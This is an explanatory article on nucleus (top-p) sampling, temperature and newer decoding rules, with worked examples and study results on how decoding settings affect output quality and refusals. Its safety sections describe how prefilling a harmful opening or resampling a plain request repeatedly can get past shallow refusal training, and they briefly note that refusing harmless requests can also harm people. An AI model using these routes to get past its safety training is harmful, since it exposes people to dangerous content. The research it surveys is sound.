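# Nucleus (top-p) sampling and the safety of language model outputs

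## How a language model picks its next word

Nucleus sampling, also known as top-p sampling, is a rule for choosing each word a language model generates. At every step, it keeps the smallest set of most likely words whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold p, then draws one of them at random. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) proposed it in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* as a remedy for machine-written text that was either repetitive or incoherent. The threshold is one of a few settings that a developer, and often a user, can change without retraining the model. It matters for safety because the same random draw that picks ordinary words can also determine whether a chatbot refuses a dangerous request.

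### From text to probabilities

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so the "next word" it picks is actually the next token. A common word is often a single token, while a rare one is split into several. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) puts the usual vocabulary size at between ten thousand and a hundred thousand tokens.

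Given the text so far, the model computes one score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits. The network first compresses the text into a single vector, a list of a few thousand numbers. Each token in the vocabulary has a vector of the same length, and the token's logit is the inner product of the two, so it is high when the token's vector points in much the same direction as the summary of the text. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, which makes it awkward to use as a probability. The softmax function does the conversion:

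P(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, exp(z) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power z, and the sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every value positive, and dividing by the sum makes the values add up to 1. The result is the next-token distribution, the probability the model gives to each token that could come next.

In an invented example, a model with a vocabulary of only five tokens is completing the sentence "She poured the tea into a". Its logits are 4 for "cup", 3 for "mug", 2 for "glass", 1 for "bowl" and 0 for "boot". Their exponentials are 54.6, 20.1, 7.4, 2.7 and 1, which sum to 85.8. "Cup" therefore has a probability of 54.6/85.8, or 63.6%, and the others have 23.4%, 8.6%, 3.2% and 1.2%.

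Only the differences between logits matter, so adding 10 to all five would not change any probability. A token whose logit is one point higher than another's is e (about 2.7) times as probable. Because an exponential is never zero, even "boot" keeps a small probability, and a real vocabulary has tens of thousands of similarly unlikely tokens. In *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators*, Wiher, Meister and Cotterell (2022) cite this property of softmax to explain why unrealistic continuations always have some probability.

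After choosing a token, the system adds it to the text, and the model computes a new distribution for the next position. A 300-token response takes 300 of these rounds. Each round depends on all the tokens chosen before it, so one odd token early on can change the rest of the response.

### The model and the decoding rule

The model produces a probability distribution, and a separate step picks a token from it. The rules and numbers that govern this step are the decoding settings. Aboulalaâ divides the step into two operations: the decoding rule may first reshape the distribution, and then it draws a token from what remains. To picture the draw, imagine the five probabilities laid end to end on a line of length 1, so that "cup" covers 0 to 0.636, "mug" covers 0.636 to 0.870, and so on. A random number between 0 and 1 falls on one of these stretches and selects its token, so 0.70 gives "mug".

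Since the two jobs are separate, one model can write very different text under different rules. Holtzman and colleagues gave GPT-2 Large, which OpenAI released in 2019, the opening of a news story about scientists who find English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. They first decoded with beam search, a method that keeps a number of the most probable partial texts (32 in this case) and returns the most probable one at the end. The output soon began repeating the name of a Mexican university. When they instead drew at random from the full distribution, the model produced a rambling passage about "Bolivian Cavalleros" that had almost nothing to do with unicorns.

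Wiher and colleagues suggest that the decoding rule may matter more than the model's architecture. They compared rules across five kinds of task and found that none was best for all of them. Deterministic rules did better on tasks whose output depends closely on the input, such as translation, and random ones did better on story writing. So a statement that a model is safe, fluent or repetitive applies to the model with particular decoding settings, even when nobody mentions them.

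### Four rules on one distribution

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, with no randomness, so the tea sentence continues with "cup" every time. Taking the most probable token at each step does not necessarily produce the most probable text, and in open-ended writing the method tends to produce repetitive loops.

Unrestricted sampling, also called pure or ancestral sampling, draws from the distribution exactly as the model produced it. In the tea example, it picks "cup" about 64 times in 100 and "boot" about once in 86. Beyond a few words, sampled text usually differs from greedy text, even though sampling picks the most likely word most often. If the most likely word had a 63.6% chance at each of ten steps, sampling would match the greedy text at all ten only about 1% of the time.

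Temperature is a number T that divides every logit before the softmax:

P(i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

At T = 1 the probabilities don't change. At T = 0.5 the gaps between logits double, so "cup" rises to 86.5% and "boot" falls to 0.03%. At T = 2 the gaps halve, so "cup" drops to 42.9% and "boot" rises to 5.8%. As T approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 100%, which is equivalent to greedy decoding. At exactly T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so software conventionally switches to greedy decoding. As T grows very large, all tokens become equally likely. Temperature never changes the ranking of the tokens or removes any of them. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, lists temperature among the most commonly used methods and describes choosing its value as largely trial and error.

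Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, sets the probability of the rest to zero, and rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. In the tea example, with k = 2, the model picks "cup" 73.1% of the time and "mug" 26.9% of the time. Rescaling distributes the removed tokens' probability among the remaining tokens in proportion to their original probabilities, regardless of whether the remaining tokens are good choices.

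| Token | Logit | Greedy | Unrestricted (T = 1) | T = 0.5 | T = 2 | Top-k, k = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| cup | 4 | 100% | 63.6% | 86.5% | 42.9% | 73.1% |
| mug | 3 | 0 | 23.4% | 11.7% | 26.0% | 26.9% |
| glass | 2 | 0 | 8.6% | 1.6% | 15.8% | 0 |
| bowl | 1 | 0 | 3.2% | 0.2% | 9.6% | 0 |
| boot | 0 | 0 | 1.2% | 0.03% | 5.8% | 0 |

Top-k sampling keeps the same number of tokens however the probability is distributed. Aboulalaâ contrasts "The capital of France is", after which one token has nearly all the probability, with "The story begins with", after which many tokens are plausible. A k of 40 lets in 39 poor candidates in the first case and may exclude good ones in the second. Nucleus sampling instead fixes the total probability to keep, so it keeps fewer tokens when the probability is concentrated and more when it is spread out.

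### How safety training acts on the distribution

A language model's first round of training teaches it to continue text. If the text asks for help with a burglary, a plausible continuation provides that help, so developers train the model further. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines safety fine-tuning as training such a model on additional data to make it safer. A widely used technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses human ratings or preferences as the reward signal. When a request is harmful, developers mostly want this training to produce a refusal, which is a response that declines a request they trained the model to decline.

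Safety training changes the model's weights, which changes the logits, so that after a harmful request the tokens that begin a refusal have much higher probability than before. It doesn't add a separate filter to the model. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) examines where in the response the change occurs. On a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions, Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and a safety-trained version of Google's Gemma 7B opened with "I am unable" in 96.7%.

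Starting a response with a stock refusal phrase can make a harmful answer much less likely, even from a model with no safety training. Qi and colleagues found that the base version of Llama-2-7B, which has had no such training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. When they forced its responses to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot" and let it continue on its own, the share fell to 2.1%. The same opening cut the Gemma base model's share from 85.4% to 1.0%. Text that begins with an apology and "I cannot" seldom goes on to comply, and a model can learn that pattern from ordinary writing.

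They also compared the next-token distributions of the trained and untrained versions at each position in a set of harmful answers. The two differed strongly over the first few tokens and much less after that. They attribute this to the lack of anything in the training that pushes the model to change later tokens. People writing example responses do not naturally start a refusal halfway through a harmful answer, and a model that has learned to open with refusals rarely generates the harmful openings that raters could have marked down. When the researchers started the response with tokens from a harmful answer, the rate at which safety-trained models continued it rose from near zero to over 50% as more tokens were inserted.

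Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so even very good training cannot make a complying opening impossible at that first position. Suppose that only two openings are possible, one that refuses and one that complies, and that the refusing one's logit is higher by d. The complying one then has a probability of 1/(1 + exp(d)), which is 1.8% for a gap of 4 and about 0.03% for a gap of 8. No finite gap makes it zero. Temperature divides the gap, so at T = 2 a gap of 8 has the effect of a gap of 4, and the probability rises from 0.03% to 1.8%. Only a rule that cuts tokens off, as greedy decoding, top-k and nucleus sampling do, can set the probability to exactly zero, and only if the complying opening falls below the cutoff. How often real models produce a complying opening in this way has to be measured.

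The idea that a single token decides whether a model refuses fits some models better than others. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) cites a finding that the first refusal token typically appears within the first 20 tokens of the response, so some preamble can come before it. The idea fits reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, even less well. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) sampled many responses to harmful queries from two small reasoning models derived from DeepSeek-R1. The vast majority began with a word like "Okay" or "Alright", including responses that ended in a refusal, so the opening token does not determine whether these models refuse. But it still influences the answer. When the researchers forced the 8-billion-parameter model to begin with a single safety-related token such as "Safety", the share of harmful queries it answered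 unsafely fell from 37.4% to 4.5%.

A failure to refuse is called a jailbreak. NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, uses the term only for attacks in which a user tries to get around restrictions on a system's output, for instance by defeating its refusals. Research on decoding needs a broader definition, because a harmful answer can also appear without any trick, when someone sends the same plain request several times and one of the sampled responses isn't a refusal. In this broader sense, a jailbreak is any input that elicits content the model's safety training should make it refuse, or any response that contains such content.

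Lowering p leaves fewer candidates. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, warns that too small a value brings the output close to greedy decoding. In the tea example, any p up to 0.636 would leave only "cup". Some people conclude that a lower p makes outputs safer, because it removes the improbable tokens that lead a response into error or out of a refusal. Others conclude that it makes outputs easier to exploit, because an attacker can learn to predict and steer a system that answers the same way every time.

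## How nucleus sampling cuts the list of candidates

The procedure that Holtzman and colleagues proposed for choosing each token comes down to five operations. With p = 0.9, they work like this on the tea sentence:

1. Sort the tokens from most to least probable: "cup" (0.636), "mug" (0.234), "glass" (0.086), "bowl" (0.032), "boot" (0.012).
2. Add up the probabilities from the top. The running totals are 0.64, 0.87, 0.96, 0.99 and 1.
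3. Cut the list after the first token that brings the total to p or more. That token is "glass", so "bowl" and "boot" drop out.
4. Rescale the remaining probabilities by dividing each one by their sum, 0.957. "Cup" rises to 66.5%, "mug" to 24.5% and "glass" to 9.0%.
5. Draw one of the three at random with these new probabilities.

In the paper's notation, the nucleus V⁽ᵖ⁾ is the smallest set of tokens for which

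Σ P(x) ≥ p

where the sum runs over the tokens x in the set, and P(x) is the probability of x given all the text so far. The total that the set actually reaches is the kept mass, p′. The rescaled distribution is

P′(x) = P(x)/p′ if x is in the nucleus, and 0 otherwise.

Rescaling multiplies the probability of every remaining token by the same factor, 1/p′, so their relative probabilities stay the same. Because p′ is never smaller than p, the factor is never larger than 1/p. At p = 0.9, no token's probability can grow by more than about 11%, and at p = 0.5 it can at most double, whether the token is harmless or harmful. Top-k sampling has no such limit. If the 40 most probable tokens together have only 20% of the probability, top-k with k = 40 makes each of them five times as likely.

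At each step, nucleus sampling removes the tail's probability, 1 − p′, and redistributes it among the tokens it keeps. This amount is at most 1 − p, so a threshold of 0.95 moves no more than 5% of the probability at any one step, although it may rule out tens of thousands of tokens.

### Peaked and flat distributions

Suppose p is 0.85 and five tokens have the probabilities 0.92, 0.04, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01. The first token's probability alone exceeds p, so the nucleus contains only that token and sampling always selects it.

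A flatter distribution might have probabilities of 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10. The running totals are 0.30, 0.55, 0.75 and 0.90, so the rule keeps four tokens and drops the fifth. Their total is slightly more than p, and rescaling gives the four tokens 33.3%, 27.8%, 22.2% and 16.7%. If p falls to 0.5, the rule still keeps one token from the peaked distribution and keeps two from the flatter one.

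| Threshold p | Peaked: tokens kept | Peaked: kept mass | Flat: tokens kept | Flat: kept mass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.92 | 1 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.92 | 2 | 0.55 |
| 0.85 | 1 | 0.92 | 4 | 0.90 |
| 0.95 | 2 | 0.96 | 5 | 1 |
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |

Lowering p from 0.85 to 0.25 changes nothing in the peaked case but removes three of the four candidates in the flat case. Changing p therefore has most of its effect at steps where the model spreads its probability widely.

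More than one set of tokens can satisfy the formula, and the sorting step determines which one is used. In the flat example, the four tokens with probabilities 0.30, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.10 add up to exactly 0.85, so they also satisfy the condition. Holtzman and colleagues specify that in practice the rule selects the highest-probability tokens. They also write that the total "exceeds" p, while their formula only requires it to reach p. The two versions differ only when a running total equals p exactly.

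At each end of p's range, nucleus sampling matches a simpler rule. When p is no higher than the top token's probability, only that token is kept, and the step is identical to greedy decoding. As p approaches 0, this becomes true of every step. (At exactly 0, an empty set would satisfy the formula, so software has to keep at least one token.) *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) describes greedy decoding as the degenerate case in which a decoding rule puts all the probability on a single token. Nucleus sampling can reach that case at individual steps even when p is far above 0, as the peaked example does at p = 0.85.

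At p = 1, the nucleus must hold all of the probability. Softmax gives every token a nonzero probability, so no token is removed and the model samples from its full distribution.

### Temperature comes first

Developers seldom set p on its own. Temperature removes no tokens, so practitioners almost always combine it with top-k or top-p, according to Aboulalaâ, who gives 0.9 to 0.95 as the usual range for p. The order of these operations affects the result. Normally, temperature reshapes the distribution before the threshold cuts it. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, a study of how models pick random numbers, Ansari (2026) applied temperature first, then top-k, then the nucleus cut.

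Dividing the logits by the temperature T has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. For example, if three tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and p is 0.75, then at T = 1 the nucleus holds the first two tokens, which together reach 0.9. After rescaling, the second token has a one-in-three chance of being sampled. At T = 0.5, the probabilities are squared to give 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, then rescaled to about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The first token now exceeds the threshold by itself, so the second can no longer be sampled, even though p has not changed.

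In the opposite order, the rule would first keep two tokens and the temperature would then sharpen their probabilities to 80% and 20%, so the second token would still appear in one draw out of five. Two systems with identical settings can therefore behave differently if they apply the steps in a different order.

High temperatures cause the opposite problem. Suppose one good token has a probability of 0.9 and 10,000 poor ones share the remaining 0.1 equally. At T = 1 and p = 0.9, the nucleus contains only the good token. At T = 2, each probability becomes its square root before rescaling, which raises small values far more than large ones. The good token's probability falls to 2.9%, and the nucleus must include 8,970 poor tokens to reach a total of 0.9.

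A top-p threshold that works well at ordinary temperatures gives little protection once a high temperature has shifted more probability to unlikely tokens. In *p-less Sampling*, Tan, Wu and Howard (2025) had models write one story for each of 100 prompts and used an automated judge to compare each story with one that the same model had written by unrestricted sampling at T = 1. With top-p at a default threshold, Llama-2-7B won 62% of these comparisons at T = 1, about 4% at T = 1.5 and none at T = 2. Mistral-7B's win rate fell from 66% at T = 1 to zero by T = 1.5.

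### The 2019 experiment

Holtzman and colleagues blamed the incoherence of unrestricted sampling on the tail of the distribution, where tens of thousands of unlikely tokens together receive too much probability. To test nucleus sampling, they had GPT-2 Large (762 million parameters) continue web pages from their opening words. They generated 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with each decoding rule and compared them with human-written text.

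One measure was repetition, which was counted when a passage ended with a phrase of two or more tokens occurring at least three times in a row. Greedy decoding produced such a loop in 73.66% of passages, nucleus sampling at p = 0.95 in 0.36%, and human writers in 0.28%. Loops tend to continue because, for nearly every phrase the researchers tried, each repetition made the model give a higher probability to the next one.

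The other main measure was perplexity, which reflects how improbable a text is under a model. A perplexity of 12 means that, on average, each token was about as hard to predict as one of 12 equally likely options. Lower perplexity is not better here, because people regularly choose words to which a model gives fairly low probability. The human passages had a perplexity of 12.38. Greedy text was far too predictable, at 1.50, and unrestricted sampling produced too many improbable words, at 22.73. Nucleus sampling came closest to the human passages, at 13.13.

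| Decoding rule | Perplexity | Repetitive passages | HUSE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human text | 12.38 | 0.28% | – |
| Greedy | 1.50 | 73.66% | – |
| Beam search, 16 beams | 1.48 | 28.94% | – |
| Unrestricted sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% | 0.67 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 10.25 | 0.66% | 0.79 |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 6.88 | 0.78% | 0.19 |
| Top-k, k = 640 | 13.82 | 0.28% | 0.94 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% | 0.97 |

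HUSE (Human Unified with Statistical Evaluation) combines quality and variety in one number. Human raters judge how typical each text is, and the model assigns the text a probability. A simple classifier then tries to separate human from machine text using only the rating and the probability. The score is near 1 when the classifier does little better than guessing and near 0 when it is almost always right. For each decoding rule, 20 people rated each of 200 texts.

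Nucleus sampling had the highest score, 0.97, but the researchers measured it on a modified version of the method. When they first applied the measure, nucleus and top-k sampling both scored nearly 0, because truncation gives most of the vocabulary a probability of zero. Real human text contains some of those tokens, and a single one is enough to identify a passage as human. The researchers therefore blended in the original distribution with a weight of 0.1. At p = 0.95, the tokens that nucleus sampling removes hold at most 5% of the probability, so the blended version drew them at most 0.5% of the time, or about once in a 200-token passage. They modified top-k the same way, which keeps the comparison between the two fair.

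Nucleus sampling's advantage over top-k is also smaller than the comparison with k = 40 suggests. At k = 640, top-k matched the human repetition rate exactly and scored 0.94. Holtzman and colleagues objected that such a large k admits unsuitable tokens whenever the distribution is peaked, and they saw signs of incoherence in the text. Their case for nucleus sampling is that one setting can handle both peaked and flat distributions.

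These results support p = 0.95 over the 2019 alternatives, on a model without safety training. They don't justify a much lower p. The same experiments found that every sampling method starts to produce repetitive text when its parameter is too small, because cutting too much makes it resemble greedy decoding.

### Rules proposed since 2019

Later methods also truncate the list of candidates but choose the cutoff differently. The simplest, epsilon sampling, drops every token below a fixed probability. Others continuously adjust the cutoff to keep the text at a chosen level of predictability.

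Locally typical sampling, which Meister and colleagues published in 2023, uses surprisal and entropy, two quantities from information theory. The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability, so unlikely tokens have a high surprisal. The entropy of a distribution is the average surprisal of its tokens, weighted by their probabilities. It is 0 when one token has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads out. The method ranks tokens by how close their surprisal is to the entropy, then adds them to the list of candidates, closest first, until their total probability reaches a threshold.

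Unlike nucleus sampling, locally typical sampling can discard the most probable token. The flat distribution above has an entropy of 1.54. The tokens with probabilities 0.20 and 0.25 have the surprisals closest to it, 1.61 and 1.39. With a threshold of 0.4, the rule would keep these two tokens and drop the one with probability 0.30.

Min-p sets the cutoff at a fraction of the top token's probability. With a fraction of 0.1, the cutoff is 0.092 in the peaked distribution, which leaves one token, and 0.03 in the flat one, which leaves all five. This helps at high temperatures. In the example with 10,000 poor tokens at T = 2, each poor token has less than a hundredth of the good token's probability, so min-p removes all 8,970 that nucleus sampling kept.

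P-less sampling, which Tan and colleagues proposed, has no setting to choose. Its cutoff is the sum of the squared probabilities, which is the chance that two independent draws from the distribution give the same token. That sum is 0.85 in the peaked distribution, where the method keeps one token, and 0.225 in the flat one, where it keeps two. The method always keeps the top token because the sum cannot exceed the largest probability.

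In its developers' tests, p-less did better than top-p mainly at high temperatures. At a temperature of 2, Llama-2-7B won 66% of its story comparisons when it used p-less and none when it used top-p. At a temperature of 1, it won 55% with p-less and 62% with top-p, although Mistral-7B still did slightly better with p-less. On school mathematics problems, Mistral-7B's accuracy averaged over temperatures from 0.5 to 2 was 0.56 with p-less, 0.52 with min-p and 0.44 with top-p. That average gives a lot of weight to temperatures that few people would choose with top-p.

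Min-p has drawn the sharpest dispute. Nguyen and colleagues, who introduced it in 2024, reported that it gave better and more varied text than top-p, and their paper was the 18th highest-scoring submission to ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference. *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch, 2025) reanalyzed the data and found that the original paper had left out a third of the human ratings, those for sampling with temperature alone. Min-p was significantly ahead in five of the reanalysis's 12 tests on ratings from the high-diversity setting. After a correction for the number of tests, only its advantage in quality over temperature-only sampling at T = 3 remained significant.

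Nguyen and colleagues responded with a second human study, in which they also applied temperature before cutting the candidate list instead of after. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, min-p beat the other samplers in that study only under conditions where it scored lower than it did at milder settings. Schaeffer and colleagues also ran the mathematics test on nine small models, each with and without instruction training, at 31 temperatures, and gave each sampler the same number of attempts to find its best setting. Min-p was mostly indistinguishable from the other samplers.

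Tan and colleagues' results fit this criticism better than they first appear to. In their story test, min-p won 58% of comparisons at T = 1.5, while top-p won 4%. At T = 1, on the same model, min-p won 57% and top-p won 62%. The newer rules have an advantage at temperatures where nucleus sampling breaks down, but the evidence for replacing it in a system that runs at a temperature of 1 or below is weak.

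In *Breaking the Likelihood Trap*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that truncation methods, including nucleus sampling, remove the tail but leave the probability heavily concentrated on the top one or two tokens, while people often choose words from further down the model's list. They cite a finding that 8% to 18% of the tokens in human text fall outside common cutoffs, across five open models and three kinds of writing. A model that uses such a cutoff cannot reproduce the passages containing those tokens.

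### How much the threshold cuts in chat models

GPT-2 often had many plausible continuations, and Holtzman and colleagues reported that the nucleus usually contained between one and a thousand tokens. With current chat models, the threshold removes much less probability at most steps.

*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured the entropy at each of more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, generated while solving competition mathematics problems at T = 1. The entropy was below 0.01 for 50.64% of the tokens, which means the top token had a probability above 99.8%. On about half of the steps, therefore, nucleus sampling at any ordinary threshold, whether p = 0.95 or p = 0.5, keeps only the token that greedy decoding would choose. Only 20% of the tokens had an entropy above 0.672, roughly that of a coin toss. *Mitigating Overthinking in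 Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) similarly reports that the 60% of tokens with the lowest entropy contributed almost nothing to the total entropy.

The uncertain steps are often the important ones. Wang and colleagues found that the lowest-entropy tokens mostly finish a word or a formula, while the highest-entropy ones include "however", "suppose" and "wait", which can send the reasoning in a new direction. Lowering the temperature only at these high-entropy steps reduced accuracy considerably more than lowering it only at the other steps. They varied temperature rather than p, but a low p would also remove candidates mostly at the high-entropy steps, since the other steps have few to remove.

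Training a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests accounts for much of this concentration. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) compared versions of Meta's Llama models with and without this training. They measured the branching factor, which is the effective number of choices per token, by taking the exponential of the average entropy over a response. Training reduced it by a factor of two to five overall and by as much as ten at the start of the response, for instance from 12 to 1.2. Safety training also changes the distribution most at the start, where many refusals begin, so a trained model usually has little more than one effective option there. These figures are somewhat lower than they would be for the full distribution, because they were calculated after cutting it at p = 0.9.

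Concentration also varies with the context. The branching factor usually declines as a response gets longer, because each new token narrows what can follow. But when the researchers replaced the start of a response with random tokens, the branching factor jumped before falling again. It also rose in a simulated agent task after a message that part of the plan had failed, though less so in heavily trained models. Measurements on ordinary prompts may therefore underestimate how many options a model has after an unusual prompt.

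Unlike most experiments on decoding, this experiment also varied p and temperature separately. The table gives each model's accuracy on science and mathematics questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test.

| Model | T = 0.6, p = 0.9 | T = 0.6, p = 1 | T = 1, p = 0.9 | T = 1, p = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 78.5% | 77.6% | 77.5% | 75.9% |
| Llama-3-70B (untrained version) | 78.0% | 74.0% | 72.0% | 63.5% |
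| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 66.3% | 65.7% | 62.7% | 59.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.0% | 61.5% | 57.5% | 50.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (untrained version) | 54.0% | 53.5% | 47.0% | 37.0% |

For the large instruction-trained model, removing the cut lowered accuracy by 0.9 points at T = 0.6 and 1.6 points at T = 1. Both differences are smaller than the reported uncertainty of two to three points. Its counterpart without instruction training lost 8.5 points at T = 1. Yang, Li and Holtzman conclude that decoding settings barely affect instruction-trained models, with drops typically under 10%. The small Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is an exception, losing seven points at T = 1 without the cut and about a fifth of its accuracy between the mildest and the loosest settings. Even after the same kind of training, the effect of p depends on model size and temperature.

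Probability concentrates even when a model has no reason to prefer one answer over another. Ansari asked open models for a random number from 1 to 30 and computed the exact probability of each answer. In all 15 pairs, the trained version chose less evenly than the untrained one. Google's Gemma 3 4B went from nearly uniform choices to answering 17 practically every time. Its distance from a uniform distribution, on a scale from 0 to 0.967, rose from 0.135 to 0.966 with training. Adding a nucleus cut at p = 0.95 and T = 1 increased this distance by a median of only 0.035 across 49 combinations of model and prompt format.

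That effect is small partly because a threshold of 0.95 cannot move more than 5% of the probability at a step. The result confirms that the usual settings leave most of the distribution alone, but it doesn't show what happens at p = 0.5.

Cutting even 5% of the probability can greatly affect an uncommon kind of output. Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model in its family, replied with a bare valid number only about 15% of the time at T = 0.7. Without a cut, all 30 numbers were possible. At p = 0.95, only 5 remained possible on one computer and 11 on another. Among valid answers, the share of the most common number rose from 58% to 80% on the first computer and to 68% on the second. The two computers used different number formats, and small rounding differences near the cutoff determined which tokens were kept.

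## What predictable, safe and exploitable mean

Lowering p makes a model's output more predictable in at least one sense, but a predictable model isn't necessarily safe or easy to exploit. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which proposes a mathematical definition of predictability, points out that a system that always produces the worst possible outcome is as predictable as one that always produces the best.

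On that definition, predictability also depends on who is predicting, because something that looks random to one observer may be obvious to another with more data or computing power. Some uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that it comes from the observer's ignorance and shrinks with study. The rest is aleatory, meaning that it comes from chance. Someone who knows that a biased coin lands heads 70% of the time still can't call every toss. A lower p reduces the chance involved in drawing a token, but it doesn't tell an outsider which tokens the model prefers. (A user's feeling of being able to predict a system, which *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) sets out to measure, is a separate matter and can be mistaken.)

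### Three kinds of predictability

In the plainest sense, a model is predictable if the same prompt produces the same text again. Let P(r) be the probability of a complete response r to a given prompt, under given decoding settings. It is the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in r. Two measures already used for single tokens also describe how often whole texts recur:

Entropy: H = −Σ P(r) log₂ P(r)

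Match probability: M = Σ P(r)²

Both sums run over all possible responses. Logarithms to base 2 give the entropy in bits, so a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1. The entropies given earlier use natural logarithms, which would give the coin toss an entropy of 0.69. M is the chance that two independent responses are identical.

Over a long response, even small chances of departing from the top token add up. If the top token has a probability of 95% at each of 100 steps, sampling from the full distribution produces the text made up entirely of top tokens only 0.6% of the time. Top-p sampling with any p up to 0.95 would produce that text every time, because it would keep only the top token at each step.

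In practice, settings that should remove all randomness don't always make a model's output repeatable. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, used such settings to run five models ten times on eight tasks. None of the models had repeatable accuracy on every task, let alone identical text. The researchers therefore score separately how often all the runs produce the same raw text and how often they produce the same final answer.

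The second score is an example of another kind of predictability, in which the same decision recurs. For safety, the relevant decision is usually whether to refuse. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sorts responses into refusals, partial answers and full compliance. His Safety Stability Index is the share of responses to a prompt that fall into the most common category:

SSI = max(n_d)/N

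Here n_d is the number of responses with decision d, and N is the total number of responses. One request for a copyrighted passage led to 10 refusals, 7 partial answers and 3 full answers, so its index was 0.5. If the model complied with a prompt all 20 times, the index would be 1. The index measures only consistency, so Larsen also reports a compliance rate, the number of full answers divided by N.

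Two identical texts contain the same decision, so decisions recur at least as often as texts do, and they can recur much more often. When Larsen took 20 samples per prompt from Llama 3.1 8B, more than half of the 876 harmful prompts got the same label every time, although the wording could vary. Similarly, outside safety, in *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), GPT-5 wrote test cases for 43 software requirements in three runs. For 33 requirements, it produced the same number of valid tests each time, though the tests may have differed.

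Measuring decisions, unlike comparing texts, requires a person or a program to label each response, which introduces error. Larsen used another language model as the judge. With greedy decoding, Qwen 2.5 7B appeared to change its decision on 81 prompts, but at least 9 of those changes came only from the judge's labeling.

In the third sense, a model is predictable if an outsider can guess its output. The best single guess is the most probable response, which is correct with probability

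G = max P(r)

Cryptographers usually express this as the min-entropy, −log₂ G. *On the Key-Uncertainty of Quantum Ciphers* describes it as a worst-case measure that suits a single sample, whereas ordinary entropy measures the average over many samples.

Two models can have the same entropy even when one is far easier to predict. *Naturally Rehearsing Passwords* (Blocki, Blum and Datta, 2013) shows this with a distribution that works equally well for chatbot responses. Suppose one model gives a stock reply half of the time and otherwise picks evenly among 2³⁸ other texts (about 275 billion). The stock reply has a surprisal of 1 bit and each of the others has 39, so the entropy is ½ × 1 + ½ × 39 = 20 bits. A second model that picks evenly among 2²⁰ texts (about a million) also has an entropy of 20 bits.

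| | Stock reply half the time | Even choice among 2²⁰ texts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entropy | 20 bits | 20 bits |
| Chance that two responses match | 25% | about 1 in a million |
| Chance that the best guess is right | 50% | about 1 in a million |

Low entropy proves that an output is easy to guess, but high entropy doesn't prove the opposite. Min-entropy never exceeds ordinary entropy, as *Inaccessible Entropy I* (2020) notes, so G is at least 2 to the power −H. If the entropy is 1 bit, for example, the best guess succeeds at least half of the time.

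G also applies only to a guesser who knows the distribution. In the tea example, someone who knows the probabilities guesses "cup" and is right 63.6% of the time, while someone who picks one of the five words at random is right 20% of the time. Similarly, a stranger may have no idea what a perfectly repeatable system will write, but they can predict the response every time once they have seen it.

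### Safety in ordinary use

Safety is about harm, and none of the measures above mentions harm. The single-attempt risk q(x) is the probability that one response to prompt x is harmful. Averaging it over the prompts that people ordinarily send gives

Average risk = Σ w(x) q(x)

where w(x) is the share of ordinary use that consists of prompt x. A model is safe, in the sense used from here on, if this average is low. How low it has to be depends on the severity of the harm and the volume of use. At ten million responses a day, a risk of one in 100,000 still produces 100 harmful responses daily. Some of these may answer innocent questions, for instance by giving the wrong dose of a medicine.

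To measure this risk, researchers have to define several things that they often leave vague. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) analyzes attack success rates, the percentages of attacks that succeed in jailbreak tests. They argue that such a rate estimates a probability, which has a clear meaning only when the researchers have stated what counts as success, which harmful requests they are sampling from, and what resources and information the attacker has. A precise definition of failure can still be unrelated to safety. For example, a test could count every response containing the word "hibiscus" as a failure.

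They also note that most jailbreak studies equate safety with refusing harmful requests, and that other researchers increasingly question this. This matters for decoding because a setting that makes a model refuse more often may also make it refuse more harmless requests. Someone who asks how to treat a burn may be harmed by a refusal.

Two models with the same average risk can also behave very differently. Suppose one always complies with 2 out of 100 harmful prompts and never with the other 98, while another complies with each of the 100 about once in fifty attempts. Anyone who sends each prompt once will get about two harmful answers from either model. Someone who keeps retrying will get harmful answers to only two of the prompts from the first model, but eventually to all 100 from the second.

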